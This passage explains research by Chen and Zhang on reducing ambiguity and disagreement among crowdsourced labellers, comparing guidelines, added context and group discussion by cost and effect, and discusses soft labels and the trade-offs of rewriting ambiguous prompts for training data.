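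The remedies also had side effects. Guidelines made the most disputed word pairs significantly more ambiguous, perhaps because they drew attention to meanings that workers had overlooked. Adding context to every item reduced ambiguity. Average disagreement rose by 2.1% for word pairs and 3.5% for comments, but neither increase was significant. Targeting the remedies may help. When Chen and Zhang simulated applying each one only to the items that seemed to need it, average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, though not significantly across the whole set.

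Adding context cost little in this experiment because the researchers already had the earlier messages and could look up example sentences. Discussion cost more. For each task, 20 people earned $20 each for a one-hour session, or $400 in total before bonuses, while one round of ratings cost $125 for word pairs and $175 for comments. The discussions produced six guidelines for the first task and five for the second. Guidelines get harder to follow as their number grows, and some led to new disagreements, such as over whether two words count as cause and effect.

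Chen and Zhang suggest extending the method to soft labels by measuring the spread within each labeller's allocation and the distance between allocations. When labellers allocate credits, the spread alone is not enough, because they may spread their credits out of doubt about the fact or doubt about what the question means. Context about the writer helps only with doubt about the question, so the developer still needs the "unclear" response to tell the two apart.

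More context doesn't always help, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found with longer passages. It can also reveal an ambiguity people had missed. In Chen and Zhang's experiment, "bank" and "money" became harder to rate after workers saw a sentence about sitting on the bank of a river.

Rewriting a prompt gives it a clearer answer but also changes the data. If a developer replaces every instance of "What is the capital of Georgia?" with "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?", labellers will agree and their credits will be easy to check. The training data will then have no examples of the question that users type. Keeping the original prompt alongside its possible readings, with credits for the answers under each, preserves those examples but requires labelling several versions.
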